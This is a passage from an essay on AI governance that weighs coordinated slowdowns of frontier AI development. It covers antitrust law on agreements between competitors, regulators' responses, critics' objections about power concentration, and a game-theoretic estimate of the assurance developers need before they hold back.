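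Lifland himself favours a much bigger first step. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. As a signal, such a pause would require a far greater sacrifice than a six-week delay, but the readiness to resume would limit the damage if China didn't respond.

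### The law on agreements between competitors

American companies that make a conditional commitment could violate the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat a pact to slow AI as an agreement to restrict output. If restricting output is the pact's only purpose, the pact is automatically illegal, and a concern for safety is unlikely to change that. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, the court weighs the benefits against the harm to competition.

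A company takes much less risk if it decides on its own to invite evaluators or delay a model than if it offers to slow down on condition that its competitors do. However, the conditional offer is the one most likely to reassure those competitors.

Even public statements can lead to lawsuits. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the merged company that includes xAI, for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. A court may well reject it, but the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the open talk that creates common knowledge.

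*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing companies discuss joint limits. Companies have since approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called the bid "moat-digging" and suspects that the leading companies want protection from competitors. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety and has offered to meet any company with a specific concern.

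Companies can also ask the department to review a plan before they carry it out. Since 2014 they have had some reassurance that they may share technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that this reassurance may not cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. The officials may be right that companies need no exemption to share safety research, but they haven't said whether companies could agree to a pause.

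### The case against slowing down

The objection that rivals won't join partly restates the assurance problem. Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. This is a good argument against slowing down alone, but a weak one against a slowdown that everyone can verify. The objection is stronger when the rivals are behind. A trailing state may keep racing even if it is certain that the leader will pause, and an agreement that freezes the current order would require it to accept second place.

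Critics also fear that pacing would concentrate power. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because small companies can't absorb the fixed cost of audits as large ones can. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially on the advice of the company that is winning. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries about giving the power to the state. He complains that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length without addressing how to control the officials who could shut it down.

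Rules that apply only to the largest training runs would spare most small companies, which answers part of Sacks's objection. But the exemption would have to end for any company that caught up, or the leaders would have no assurance that it would hold back. Independent evaluators would help with Karpf's concern more than with Le Pogam's, because officials could still misuse accurate findings.

Finally, developers lose something by waiting even if everyone waits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a slower pace might delay other cures. Suppose the benefits each developer loses in a joint slowdown are worth 0.5 on the scale used above. Holding back with everyone else is then worth −0.5 instead of 0, and the required chance that all the others hold back rises from 44% to 62%. With five independent rivals, a developer must be 91% sure that each will hold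 back. If the lost benefits are worth more than 1, a developer does better to build even when it is certain that all the others will hold back, so verification would not change its decision.
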